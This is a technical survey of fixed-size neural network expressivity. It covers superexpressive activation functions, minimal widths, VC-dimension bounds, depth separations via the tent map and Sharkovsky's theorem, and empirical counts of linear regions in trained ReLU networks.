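3. Two neurons in the third hidden layer cancel the −1 and multiply by a number that contains the stored integer. One receives 2 × 1451/128 = 22.67 and returns 22. The other receives an eighth of that, 2.83, and returns 2.
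4. The output computes 22 − 8 × 2 = 6 and converts this number of steps into a height.

The network therefore has d + 3 hidden neurons for d inputs. With a skip connection, which lets the output also take a value directly from the second hidden layer, d + 2 are enough. The output then uses 22.67 without rounding it and gets 6.67 instead of 6, an error of less than one step. Dmitry Yarotsky had already reached d + 2 with a skip connection, but he needed two different activation functions and had no explicit formula for the weight that encodes the target. In the construction described here, every parameter is a rational number given by a formula.

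### A catalogue of digits, and d + 1 neurons

The smallest network uses the activation function itself to read digits. For negative inputs, this function rounds down. From 0 onwards, it is a catalogue of digits instead of polynomials, and each digit occupies a stretch of length 1. The catalogue begins with the one-digit numbers in base 2, which are 0 and 1. It continues with all two-digit numbers in base 3, from 00, 01 and 02 up to 22, then all three-digit numbers in base 4, all four-digit numbers in base 5, and so on, so that every finite list of digits appears somewhere.

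A single neuron can then look up a height. Its bias gives the position where the right list begins, the first layer adds the cell number, and the activation function returns the digit at the resulting position. For example, the heights 3, 5, 6 and 2 appear as 3562000 among the seven-digit numbers in base 8, and this entry begins at position 7,578,590. For cell 2, the neuron receives 7,578,592 and returns 6. The whole network has d neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

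In this example, removing two neurons raises the stored integer from 1451 to more than seven million. Cheng and colleagues tested their networks in exact arithmetic on six functions of two or three variables, checking about 3,000 points in each test, and every error was within the tolerance. One of the functions was ½ sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂), which takes three neurons. Tightening its tolerance from 1/2 to 1/128 increases the grid from 196 cells to 649,636 and the integer from 1,497 binary digits to about 12.5 million. Cheng and colleagues' theorems on bit complexity concern how far such growth can be avoided.

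The three-neuron network is also the slowest to build. At the finer tolerance, it took about four hours of computing to find where the right section of the catalogue starts, although the result can be reused for other targets. The five-neuron network with the floor-exponential function took 19 milliseconds to build from the same heights.

### Why fewer neurons cannot do it

For two or more inputs, Cheng and colleagues prove that d + 1 is the minimum at any depth. The proof holds for any activation function with a finite integral over every bounded interval, including functions with jumps.

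If the first hidden layer has fewer than d neurons, the inputs can change in some direction without altering any of that layer's weighted sums. With two inputs and one first-layer neuron, this direction runs along the ridges of the corrugated sheet. Later layers can't detect the change, because the inputs enter the network only through the first layer. The network therefore gives the same output at any two points that differ only in this direction. If the target has different heights at those points, the network is off by at least half the difference at one of them.

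So the first hidden layer needs at least d neurons. Because a single hidden layer of fixed width fails, as the argument with derivatives showed, a later layer must contain at least one more neuron, for a total of at least d + 1. With one input, however, a single neuron is enough, by Guliyev and Ismailov's result.

For networks with several outputs, the minimum number of neurons is d plus the number of outputs. If the last hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are outputs, the outputs cannot fill the whole space. For instance, three outputs computed from two neurons always lie on one plane.

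### Continuous activation functions fall short at d = 2

The digit catalogue is discontinuous, since it jumps from one whole number to the next. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for two inputs, no network with three hidden neurons and a continuous activation function can approximate every continuous function on the square. The earlier arguments rule out every arrangement of the three neurons except two in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

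In this arrangement, the inputs affect the output only through a single number h, so two points with the same h get the same output. h is the sum of one function of u and one function of v, where u and v are the two first-layer weighted sums. The target in the proof is close to a cone whose height is 0 at the centre of the square and increases with distance from it.

If a point at least 1/4 away from the centre has the same h as the centre, the network gives both the same output, although their heights differ by at least 0.23. Otherwise, since h is continuous, it stays on one side of its central value everywhere outside the disc of radius 1/4. If it stays above, then along the line through the centre on which only u changes, h is higher at both ends than in the middle, so there are two points, one on each side of the centre, where h has the same value.

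If both points then move together in the direction in which only v changes, h changes by the same amount for both, so they still share a value of h along two parallel segments. The network has to give matching outputs all along these segments. A perfectly round cone could satisfy this condition, so Cheng and colleagues make theirs slightly lopsided by adding a small cubic term. With this term, no pair of segments that the argument can produce has matching heights throughout, so some error always remains.

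The result depends on the strict test, in which the largest error anywhere must be small. If only the average error must be small, d + 1 neurons with a continuous activation function are enough. Cheng and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp, making the ramps shorter and shorter towards the far left. They then shift the first layer's inputs so far left that only a tiny part of the cube lands on a ramp. The error there may be large, but it hardly affects the average. Nobody yet knows the minimum number of neurons for continuous activation functions under the strict test.

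### Built by hand, not trained

None of these networks was trained on data. Maiorov and Pinkus prove that a suitable activation function exists, while Guliyev and Ismailov, and Cheng and colleagues, calculate the parameters from a known target function. Cheng and colleagues say that their results concern what a network can represent, not practical training.

Ordinary training would have little chance of finding these parameters. The digit catalogue is flat except at its jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way gradient descent should move the bias. Guliyev and Ismailov's smooth function does have a slope, but its neighbouring entries are unrelated. In the table of their first seven polynomials, adding 2 to the bias turns the rising line x into the falling line −1 − x.

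These networks can also fit any labels of 1 and −1 on any finite set of distinct points, even though their number of neurons is fixed. Some continuous function takes those labels as its values at the points, and a network that stays within 1/2 of that function has the right sign at every point. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their networks have infinite VC dimension. The sine rule also has infinite VC dimension, but there are some sets of points for which it cannot produce every labelling. The three-neuron network for two inputs can produce every labelling of every finite set of points in the square.

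## Which activation functions allow this and which rule it out

The networks with one neuron and with d + 1 neurons depend on activation functions that their designers filled with polynomials or digits in advance. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) proves that such specially designed functions aren't necessary, because a network of fixed size that uses only sine and arcsine can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube to any accuracy. Yarotsky calls a set of activation functions with this property superexpressive.

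The same paper proves that most activation functions used in practice are not superexpressive. These include ReLU, the logistic function and tanh, which is the logistic function rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The proof depends on how often a network's output can cross zero.

### A line wound round a torus

If we multiply 1 and √2 by the same number s and keep only the fractional parts, we get a point in the unit square. As s grows, the point moves in a straight line, and whenever it leaves through one edge it re-enters through the opposite one. Gluing opposite edges together turns the square into a torus, the surface of a ring, so the line winds round the torus. Because its slope is irrational, the line never closes up, and it eventually passes as close as we like to every point on the torus.

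Suppose the fractional parts of s and s × √2 should be near 0.3 and 0.8. With s = 13.3 they are 0.3 and about 0.809, since 13.3 × √2 is about 18.809. With s = 153.3 they are 0.3 and about 0.799, which is closer.

Restricting s to whole numbers shows why every point is within reach. The first fraction is then always 0, while the second takes infinitely many different values between 0 and 1, so some of them must lie very close together. The difference between two close values is a small step that can be repeated. For example, 5√2 is about 7.071, so increasing s by 5 moves the second fraction by about 0.071, and increasing s by 29 moves it by about 0.012.

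The same holds for any number of values that are linearly independent over the rationals. A single s brings all the fractional parts close to any chosen targets. Like Boué's α, s specifies a whole list, but there is no method for writing it down digit by digit.

The positions 1, 2, 3 and so on in a list are not independent, so Yarotsky first applies another function to them. This function can't be a polynomial, because a polynomial's values at evenly spaced points always satisfy a fixed relation. For example, every quadratic q satisfies q(1) − 3q(2) + 3q(3) − q(4) = 0.

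Yarotsky proves that any analytic function other than a polynomial works with a suitable scaling of the positions. There are only countably many relations with rational coefficients, so if every small scale satisfied one of them, some single relation would hold at uncountably many scales. An analytic function would then have to satisfy that relation at all small scales, which only polynomials can do.

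### From a list to a curve

The rest of the construction resembles the networks that store heights as digits. It rounds the input to a cell, then looks up that cell's height. The floor function does the rounding directly, and Yarotsky proves that floor together with any non-polynomial analytic function is also superexpressive.

A network with sine and arcsine activations has to build a substitute for the floor function. The combination arcsin(sin πx)/π is a triangular wave, and adding x turns it into a staircase whose flat steps alternate with ramps. On the ramps, the staircase gives the wrong cell number. Yarotsky therefore splits the target function into four overlapping pieces. Each piece has its own shifted staircase and is zero on that staircase's ramps. The network approximates the pieces separately and adds them up.

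Switching a piece off on its ramps requires multiplying two signals, which neurons can do approximately. For small δ, the sum σ(z₀ + δx) + σ(z₀ − δx) − 2σ(z₀) is nearly proportional to x², and squares give products through the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Kolmogorov's theorem extends the result to d inputs, with a number of neurons that grows like d².

### A triangular wave with a smooth left half

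In *Deep Network Approximation*, Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang need only one activation function. For positive inputs, it is a triangular wave that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, repeating every 2 units. For negative inputs, it is the smooth softsign function, z/(1 + |z|), which approaches −1 as the input becomes more negative.

The left half makes the positions independent. A neuron that receives 1 − π − k returns 1/(π + k) − 1, and the numbers 1/(π + 1), 1/(π + 2), 1/(π + 3), ... are linearly independent over the rationals. If they weren't, clearing the fractions would give a polynomial equation for π with rational coefficients, and π satisfies none. Another neuron multiplies 1/(π + k) by a weight w and applies the wave. With the right w, its outputs match any list of values between 0 and 1 as closely as desired.

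For the samples 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, which also served to illustrate Boué's formula, w = 21.74 comes within 0.05:

| Position k | 21.74/(π + k) | Output of the wave | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.249 | 0.751 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.228 | 0.228 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.540 | 0.460 | 0.50 |

Finding w soon becomes impractical as the number of samples grows. Suppose one tries only weights that match the first sample exactly, and the other outputs behave like random numbers. Fitting ten samples to within 0.01 would then take around 50⁹ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) tries. Yarotsky considers the corresponding search in his construction infeasible in practice, even for fairly small data sets.

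A network of fixed size can still be large. For d inputs, Shen, Yang and Zhang's network has 11 hidden layers of width 36d(2d + 1). With two inputs, it has 3,960 neurons and 81,555 adjustable parameters, with the rest set to 0. With one input, five layers of width 36 are enough.

This activation function works in ordinary training software because a computer can evaluate both the function and its slope. Shen, Yang and Zhang report better experimental results when they replace ReLU with it, but they do not claim that training will find the parameters in the theorem. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with a 2025 version that has adjustable parameters in the activation function and can be trained in practice. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the guarantee to show that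 networks of fixed size can approximate a function's derivatives as well as its values.

### What sine cannot do alone

Whether sine needs a partner is an open question. Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, approaches it by separating three abilities that are easy to confuse. For networks of fixed size with one input, his results are:

| Network | Infinite VC dimension | Fits any values at any finite set of points | Approximates every continuous curve |
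|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, logistic or tanh neurons | no | no | no |
| One layer of sine neurons | yes | no | no |
| A layer of sine neurons followed by a single sine neuron | yes | yes | no |
| Sine and arcsine neurons | yes | yes | yes |

A single sine neuron, even with a bias, cannot give five evenly spaced points the signs plus, plus, plus, minus, plus. On a sine wave, the values at a point's two neighbours add up to a fixed multiple of the value at that point. The first three values are positive, so the multiple must be positive. The fourth point also has positive neighbours, so its value would have to be positive. The outputs of a layer with more sine neurons satisfy a similar equation with more terms.

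Adding one sine neuron in a second layer removes this restriction. The network can then match any finite training set as closely as desired, but it can hardly ever follow the true curve over the whole interval. Yarotsky considers this combination especially dangerous. He conjectures that all sine networks of fixed size have the same limitation, because they lack the flat steps that arcsine helps to produce.

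Even sine does not allow this if its inputs stay within fixed bounds, because Yarotsky shows that a formula built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sine and arcsine then has finite VC dimension. Sine allows it only if the wave can repeat without limit, which requires weights that can grow without limit.

### An ordinary-looking curve with infinite VC dimension

An activation function can contain an endless wave without looking like one. In 1992 Eduardo Sontag constructed a smooth, increasing sigmoidal function with which two hidden neurons have infinite VC dimension. The following function works in this way:

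σ(z) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π + cos(z)/(100(1 + z²))

The function rises steadily from 0 to 1. The last term adds a ripple that never exceeds 0.01 and has shrunk below 0.0001 by z = 10. On a plot, the curve looks the same as it would without the ripple.

Now give two neurons the weights w and −w, add their outputs and subtract 1. The arctangent of −z is minus the arctangent of z, so those terms cancel, but the ripples add up:

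σ(wx) + σ(−wx) − 1 = cos(wx)/(50(1 + w²x²))

The denominator is always positive, so the output has the sign of cos(wx). The weight 1,011π again labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 minus, plus, minus, as it did in the sine classifier. The outputs are about −0.0000002, 0.00002 and −0.002. The VC dimension depends only on their signs, so their small size doesn't matter.

One neuron with this function can cross each level only once, because the function always increases. Adding the outputs of two neurons with opposite input weights cancels the increase and leaves the wave. An activation function can therefore be smooth, bounded and increasing and still allow infinite VC dimension.

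In an earlier paper, *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, Sontag states that there is an analytic sigmoidal function with which a single neuron can label every finite set of points in every possible way. He considers this function too complicated for any reasonable implementation, but the ripple function can be written in one line.

Yarotsky turns a similar ripple into a complete superexpressive activation function:

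- −1/z for z below −1
- (z arcsin z + √(1 − z²))/π + 3z/2 + 2 for z from −1 to 1
- 7 − 3/z + sin(πz)/(πz²) for z above 1

The function increases smoothly from 0 to 7. The slope of the middle part is arcsin(z)/π + 3/2, so the difference between the outputs of two neurons with nearly equal inputs gives arcsine. In the right part, subtracting the constant and multiplying by powers of z recovers the full sine wave. The formula in Yarotsky's paper omits the "+ 2" and has sin z instead of sin(πz), so the parts do not join up. A post on the Julia programming language's forum, *Superexpressive Activation function (paper) and "Three Hidden Layers Are Enough" paper*, pointed out both errors.

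### Counting zeros

The logistic function has no hidden wave, and for two neurons there is a short proof that they can change sign only a few times. With one input, the network is

F(x) = a₁/(1 + e^(−w₁x − b₁)) + a₂/(1 + e^(−w₂x − b₂)) + c

Multiplying by both denominators, which are always positive, leaves the zeros where they are and gives a sum of four exponentials:

A + B e^(−w₁x) + C e^(−w₂x) + D e^(−(w₁ + w₂)x)

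Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative is zero somewhere, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Differentiating the sum removes the constant A. Dividing the result by one of the remaining exponentials turns that term into a constant, which the next differentiation removes. The division doesn't change the zeros, because an exponential is never zero. After three rounds, only one exponential is left, and it has no zeros, so the original sum has at most three, unless it is zero everywhere.

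A network with two logistic neurons in one layer has at most three zeros on a line, whatever the size or precision of its weights. It therefore cannot give five points on the line alternating labels, so its VC dimension is at most 4. Sontag shows that k sigmoidal neurons can label any 2k points on a line in every way, so the VC dimension is exactly 4, one more than for two ReLU neurons. By the same argument, a network with m logistic neurons in one layer has at most 2ᵐ − 1 zeros.

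A. G. Khovanskii proved a much more general theorem that limits the number of zeros of Pfaffian functions. These are built from a chain of functions in which each function's derivative is a polynomial in the input, the function itself and the functions before it. The logistic function σ qualifies because its derivative is σ − σ². The limit depends on the length of the chain and the degrees of the polynomials, but not on their coefficients.

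Sine qualifies on any bounded interval, with a chain that becomes more complex as the interval grows. It doesn't qualify on the whole line, because its derivative is cosine and cosine's derivative is minus sine, so neither can come before the other in the chain.

Yarotsky derives his negative result from this theorem. The result covers activation functions made of finitely many Pfaffian parts, including ReLU, the step function, the logistic function, tanh and the Gaussian bell curve. A network of fixed size that uses any mixture of them is Pfaffian on a limited number of intervals, so the number of times it can change sign has an upper limit N. If a sine wave of height 1 changes sign more than N times, the network cannot approximate it with an error below 1, because the approximation would have to change sign at least as often.

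A ReLU network built by Bournez and colleagues in 2025 has a fixed size and approximates arbitrary continuous functions. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* explains that this network needs an encoding of the target function as part of its input, so it is not a counterexample.

### Bounds in numbers of weights and layers

Angus Macintyre and Sontag proved in 1993 that logistic networks have finite VC dimension, using a result from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Their proof left open whether the VC dimension has an upper bound that is polynomial in the number of parameters. Karpinski and Macintyre found such a bound in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*. It grows like (lm)² for l parameters and m neurons. They counted the connected regions into which the data points divide the space of possible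 weights, again using Khovanskii's theorem.

The limit far exceeds the VC dimension of very small networks. For a network with two logistic neurons and seven parameters, counting the output as a third computing unit, the explicit formula gives about 1,100, but the VC dimension is 4. For large networks, *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* (Koiran and Sontag, 1995) shows that continuous activation functions can achieve a VC dimension of at least the square of the number of weights. Karpinski and Macintyre's limit allows up to the fourth power of the number of weights, since a network normally has at least as many weights as neurons.

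Mathematicians know the VC dimension of ReLU networks much more precisely. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times W L log W, and gives examples that reach a constant times W L log(W/L). In terms of W and the number of neurons U, the largest possible VC dimension grows in proportion to WU.

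| Activation function | Upper limit on the VC dimension, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Step | W log W |
| ReLU | W L log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | W² |
| Logistic | (W × number of neurons)² |
| Sine | none |

Depth therefore affects the limit for ReLU but not for step neurons. With the same number of weights, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the limit for ReLU.

*A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) uses such limits to derive lower bounds on error. For a sufficiently rich class of target functions, a ReLU network's error on the hardest target cannot fall faster than a fixed power of 1/(WL), apart from logarithmic factors, even when the error is averaged over the inputs. Superexpressive networks have no such lower bound on their error.

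With ordinary activation functions, the number of parameters is a much better guide to what a network can fit than it is in Boué's formula. A stricter test than the VC dimension requires a formula to produce every labelling of every typical arrangement of k points, not just of one favourable arrangement. According to Yarotsky, Sontag proved in 1997 that formulas closely related to Pfaffian functions need at least (k − 1)/2 parameters to pass this test. Such a formula with seven parameters can therefore pass it for at most 15 points, however many digits each parameter has.

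A small ReLU or tanh network that processes its input in a single pass can produce only patterns of limited complexity. If a network instead applies the same weights at each step of a sequence, this limit grows with the length of the sequence, even though the network stays the same size. Koiran and Sontag, in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find that for recurrent networks of logistic neurons with w weights and sequences of length k, the largest possible VC dimension lies between the orders of wk and w⁴k².

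## Two neurons per layer, repeated through depth

A ReLU network of fixed size can change direction only a limited number of times, but the limit rises steeply when the same neurons stand in successive layers instead of side by side. The standard example has two neurons per layer, and every layer computes the same function, the tent map:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

From x = 0 to x = 1/2, only the first neuron is active, so T(x) = 2x. Beyond 1/2, the second neuron subtracts 4(x − 1/2), so T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

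### Folding the interval

To repeat the map, feed its output into another copy. The output sum needs no neuron of its own, because the two neurons of the next layer can take 2h₁ − 4h₂ as their input, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the layer before. So k repetitions take k layers of two neurons. For x = 0.3, three layers give:

| Layer | Input | h₁ | h₂ | 2h₁ − 4h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
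| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Now take all inputs at once. T(x) passes through 1/2 at x = 1/4 and again at x = 3/4, so the second copy bends the graph there, and the bend at 1/2 remains. T(T(x)) is

- 4x from 0 to 1/4
- 2 − 4x from 1/4 to 1/2
- 4x − 2 from 1/2 to 3/4
- 4 − 4x from 3/4 to 1

This is two teeth with four straight pieces. A third copy adds a bend in the middle of each piece, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and gives four teeth with eight pieces of slope 8 or −8.

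Each further repetition doubles the number of pieces. Suppose k repetitions give a graph with 2ᵏ pieces that alternately rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, and we add one more tent in front. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the new tent's output 2x rises from 0 to 1, so the left half of the new graph is the old graph at half the width. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the output falls from 1 back to 0, so the right half is the mirror image of the left. The graph falls to 0 at the middle and then rises again, so the two pieces that meet there don't merge, and the new graph has 2ᵏ⁺¹ pieces.

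There is also a description in binary digits. Applying T k times removes the first k digits of x after the point and, if the last digit removed was a 1, flips all the digits that are left. Boué's decoder works in nearly the same way, and the logistic map 4z(1 − z) that he used is a curved version of the tent. (A computer that stores x with a limited number of digits runs out of them after enough repetitions.)

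Ten layers produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, using 20 neurons and 61 parameters. In a single hidden layer, each neuron adds only one bend, so the sawtooth's 1,023 bends require at least 1,023 neurons. The exact number is 1,024, for a total of 3,073 parameters. One neuron per bend is not enough because the slope changes by 2,048 at every bend, so the slope of the first piece would have to be a multiple of 2,048, and it is 1,024. The tent needs two neurons for its one bend for the same reason.

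The drawback of using so few neurons is that all the teeth are identical. Every height strictly between 0 and 1 occurs at 1,024 different inputs, and later layers receive the same number for all of them, so the network cannot make one tooth taller without changing the others. If the layers after the ten tent layers compute a curve g, it appears 1,024 times across the interval, with every other copy mirrored.

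### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used the repeated tent to prove that deep networks can need exponentially fewer neurons than shallow ones. He took 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labeled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which the k-fold tent fits exactly.

The proof that shallow networks fail relies on counting linear pieces. The sum of two piecewise linear functions can bend only where one of them bends, so if they have p and q pieces, their sum has at most p + q. Composing them can give as many as pq, because each piece of the inner function can take values across all the pieces of the outer one. By induction, a network with l layers of m ReLU neurons has at most (2m)ˡ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with the number of neurons per layer but exponentially with the number of layers.

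A curve with few pieces crosses the height 1/2 only a few times, and all points between two consecutive crossings get the same label. A single layer of 20 neurons produces a curve with at most 21 pieces, which crosses 1/2 at most 21 times. These crossings divide 1,024 points with alternating labels into at most 22 groups. The network mislabels about half of each group, making at least 501 errors in total, compared with about 512 for random guessing.

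In Telgarsky's general statement, a network with l layers mislabels at least a sixth of the points if it has no more than 2^((k−3)/l − 1) neurons per layer. With k = 43, a network with two layers of 524,288 neurons each still mislabels at least a sixth of the points, whereas 43 tents need 86 neurons in total. A recurrent network can match the 43 tents by applying one set of weights 43 times.

A network could fail on points with alternating labels while following the sawtooth well elsewhere. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) therefore uses the average distance between the curves over the whole interval. For every k, it gives a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ nodes can match to within an average error of 1/64. Similar limits hold for networks that take maxima or use piecewise polynomials. For k = 10,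 the deep network has 2,008 layers and its sawtooth has more than 10³⁰² pieces, so the theorem has little bearing on problems that someone might want to solve.

Mukherjee and Talukdar compare the result to older theorems showing that shallow logic circuits must be exponentially larger to compute the same functions as certain deeper ones. They also point out that the gap between deep and shallow networks already appears with a single input.

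The same 2016 paper also proves a limit on what deep networks can fit. Given enough points with random labels, a deep network with p parameters and l layers almost certainly gets at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever values its parameters take. The number of points required is proportional to p × l², apart from a logarithmic factor. Depth allows an enormous number of alternations, but only in patterns determined by a few parameters.

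### Which functions become complicated when repeated

Repeating a layer doesn't necessarily make the function more complex. With its output weights halved, the tent rises with slope 1 to a height of 1/2 before it falls. Its outputs then all lie between 0 and 1/2, and it leaves numbers in that range unchanged, so a thousand layers compute the same two-piece function as one.

In *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019) found that periodic points distinguish the two cases. A point has period n if it first returns to where it started after n applications of the function. The full tent has a point of period 3, since it sends 2/9 to 4/9, 4/9 to 8/9 and 8/9 back to 2/9.

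A theorem that Oleksandr Sharkovsky proved in 1964 arranges all the whole numbers in an unusual order:

3, 5, 7, …, then 2 × 3, 2 × 5, 2 × 7, …, then 4 × 3, 4 × 5, …, and at the very end …, 8, 4, 2, 1

If a continuous function from an interval to itself has a point of some period, it also has points of every period further along the list. A function with period 3 therefore has all periods.

Period 3 also forces exponential growth, and the tent's cycle shows why. Let A be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and B the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. The function sends the ends of A to the ends of B, so its graph over A must sweep across B. It sends the ends of B to 8/9 and 2/9, so its graph over B must sweep across both A and B. Each further repetition turns a sweep across A into one across B, and a sweep across B into one across each. Starting from one of each, the number of sweeps across B grows at least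 as fast as the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The ratio between successive Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. The argument uses only the cycle and continuity, so it holds for any continuous function with a point of period 3. The tent's growth is faster, doubling with each repetition.

Chatziafratis and colleagues extend this to every period that is not a power of two. For period 5, the guaranteed growth factor is about 1.38 per repetition. There is no such guarantee for powers of two. For example, the function 1 − x has period 2, and repeating it only alternates between x and 1 − x. They also construct a piecewise linear function with period 4 whose number of sweeps grows by one with each repetition.

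They warn that a small change in slope can remove a period. A tent whose slope μ is exactly the golden ratio has a point of period 3, but one with a slightly smaller slope has none. The number of pieces still grows exponentially, however. After k repetitions every piece has slope μᵏ or −μᵏ, and since no piece can be taller than 1, none can be wider than 1/μᵏ. So any slope above 1, up to 2, gives at least μᵏ pieces, which puts the boundary for exponential growth in tents at slope 1.

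It is doubtful whether this helps with real tasks. Chatziafratis and colleagues admit that current techniques seem unable to work out the period behind a practical prediction task. In their training test, they trained networks with six neurons per layer on 8,000 points, arranged in eight blocks with alternating labels. The error fell as they added layers, and accuracy reached 99.04% with five layers. But eight blocks are far too few to show exponential growth, and a single layer of 30 neurons could separate them too.

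### How many pieces ordinary networks have

The tent network uses just one of a huge number of possible settings of the weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied ReLU networks with random weights, which is how training normally starts. They proved that the average number of pieces on a stretch of the input grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, so arranging the same neurons in more layers does not increase that average.

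A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses zero, so to add many bends, the sum has to cross zero many times. This happens in the tent network because each layer's output repeatedly covers the full range from 0 to 1. Random weights are not coordinated in this way, so a typical neuron's sum crosses zero only a few times.

To see whether training changes this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and counted the pieces exactly along 100 lines through the space of images in each of six runs. At the start there was about one piece per neuron. The count dipped a little early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to the number of neurons throughout, while the networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy on new images. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parameters of a sawtooth network, and most of the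 pieces disappeared.

Digits may not require many pieces, so in a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick chose tasks that reward having more of them. In one task, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise random labels for points in a plane. In a plane the pieces are polygons, and their expected number is about half the square of the number of neurons, or 4,608 for 96 neurons. Networks that memorised more points ended up with more polygons, but never more than a small multiple of the initial number. Along a line the same network has about 96 pieces, although the upper limit for its layers is 33³, or 35,937.

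Newer counts agree. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 7,060 regions for networks of depth 4 and width 128, against an upper bound of 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with three equal layers on curves with a known number of pieces and recorded the smallest network that came within 0.02 of the curve everywhere:

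| Pieces in the target | Neurons needed in theory, at least | Neurons needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | no success with up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | no success with up to 192 |

The theoretical column is a lower bound, but the gap is still striking, since a single layer of four neurons can represent any continuous curve with four pieces on an interval. The exact figures mean little because they come from three runs per size and one training recipe. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training rather than the architecture.

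They also repeated the memorisation test with three layers of 32 neurons and found that the number of regions can collapse. The square they examined had about 1,150 regions at the start of training. By the end, the number had risen to about 4,200 with 500 random points but fallen to 41 with 10,000, where the network no longer formed a useful boundary between the labels. The network has only about 2,250 parameters, so the collapse looks like a training failure caused by giving it more points than it could memorise.

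More linear regions aren't always better. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which a sudden drop in the number of regions late in training coincided with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors.

A trained network can have exponentially many pieces if training starts from suitable weights. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that a network of depth d has exactly 2ᵈ pieces at the start and keeps them during training. On convex curves, their networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than networks that started from random weights. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem also assumes that no two connections share a weight. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights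 at every step, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### What a count of pieces measures

A network can be easy to understand even if its graph has a huge number of pieces, each with its own formula. The tent network with 100 layers has 200 neurons and about 10³⁰ pieces, far too many to list, but the rule "double the number, fold back whatever exceeds 1, and do this 100 times" describes it completely. We can also use the rule to work out properties of the whole graph. The peaks are at the odd multiples of 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the average height is exactly 1/2, because every piece is a straight line between heights 0 and 1. ARC wants explanations that let us derive properties like these.

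So the count measures how long an explanation would be if it went through the pieces one at a time. Researchers do explain very small trained networks this way, and when the weights follow no rule, there may be no shorter explanation. This method is a poor choice for the tent network because it makes no use of the repeated layers.

A reader would soon notice the repetition in the version given here, because every layer after the first has the same six parameters. But rescaling can hide it. Suppose each of the 200 neurons has its incoming weights and bias multiplied by a different positive factor, and its outgoing weights divided by the same factor. The network would still compute exactly the same sawtooth, but no two layers would be alike. A reader would have to undo the rescaling to find the one-line description.

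The noise experiment shows most clearly how the number of pieces differs from the length of the description. A sawtooth network has very many pieces and a very short description. Adding random noise leaves it with far fewer pieces, but its layers no longer match, so an exact description must list every parameter separately.

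## Two neurons with feedback, from rest to chaos

With feedback, two neurons are enough to repeat the tent map any number of times:

h₁ ← ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂)

h₂ ← ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1/2)

Each step applies the tent map to 2h₁ − 4h₂. This doubles any small error, but the value stays between 0 and 1, so the network is chaotic.

These weights were chosen to produce the tent, but a network this small can be chaotic without such careful design. Two logistic neurons without biases become chaotic when their weights are large enough, and the steps leading to chaos are known in detail.

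### One neuron settles or alternates

A single neuron with feedback computes h ← σ(wh + b). Suppose σ never decreases, as with ReLU, the logistic function and tanh.

If w is positive, the higher of two states leads to a next state at least as high as the lower one does. So if the second state is above the first, the third is at least as high as the second, and so on. The states never fall, so if they are bounded they must level off. If the second state is below the first, the states never rise, and they level off in the same way.

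If w is negative, each step reverses the order, but two steps restore it, so the argument applies to every second state. The even-numbered states approach a limit, and so do the odd-numbered states. If the two limits are equal, the neuron comes to rest, and if they differ, it ends up alternating between them. With w = −10 and b = 5, for example, a logistic neuron ends up alternating between 0.007 and 0.993.

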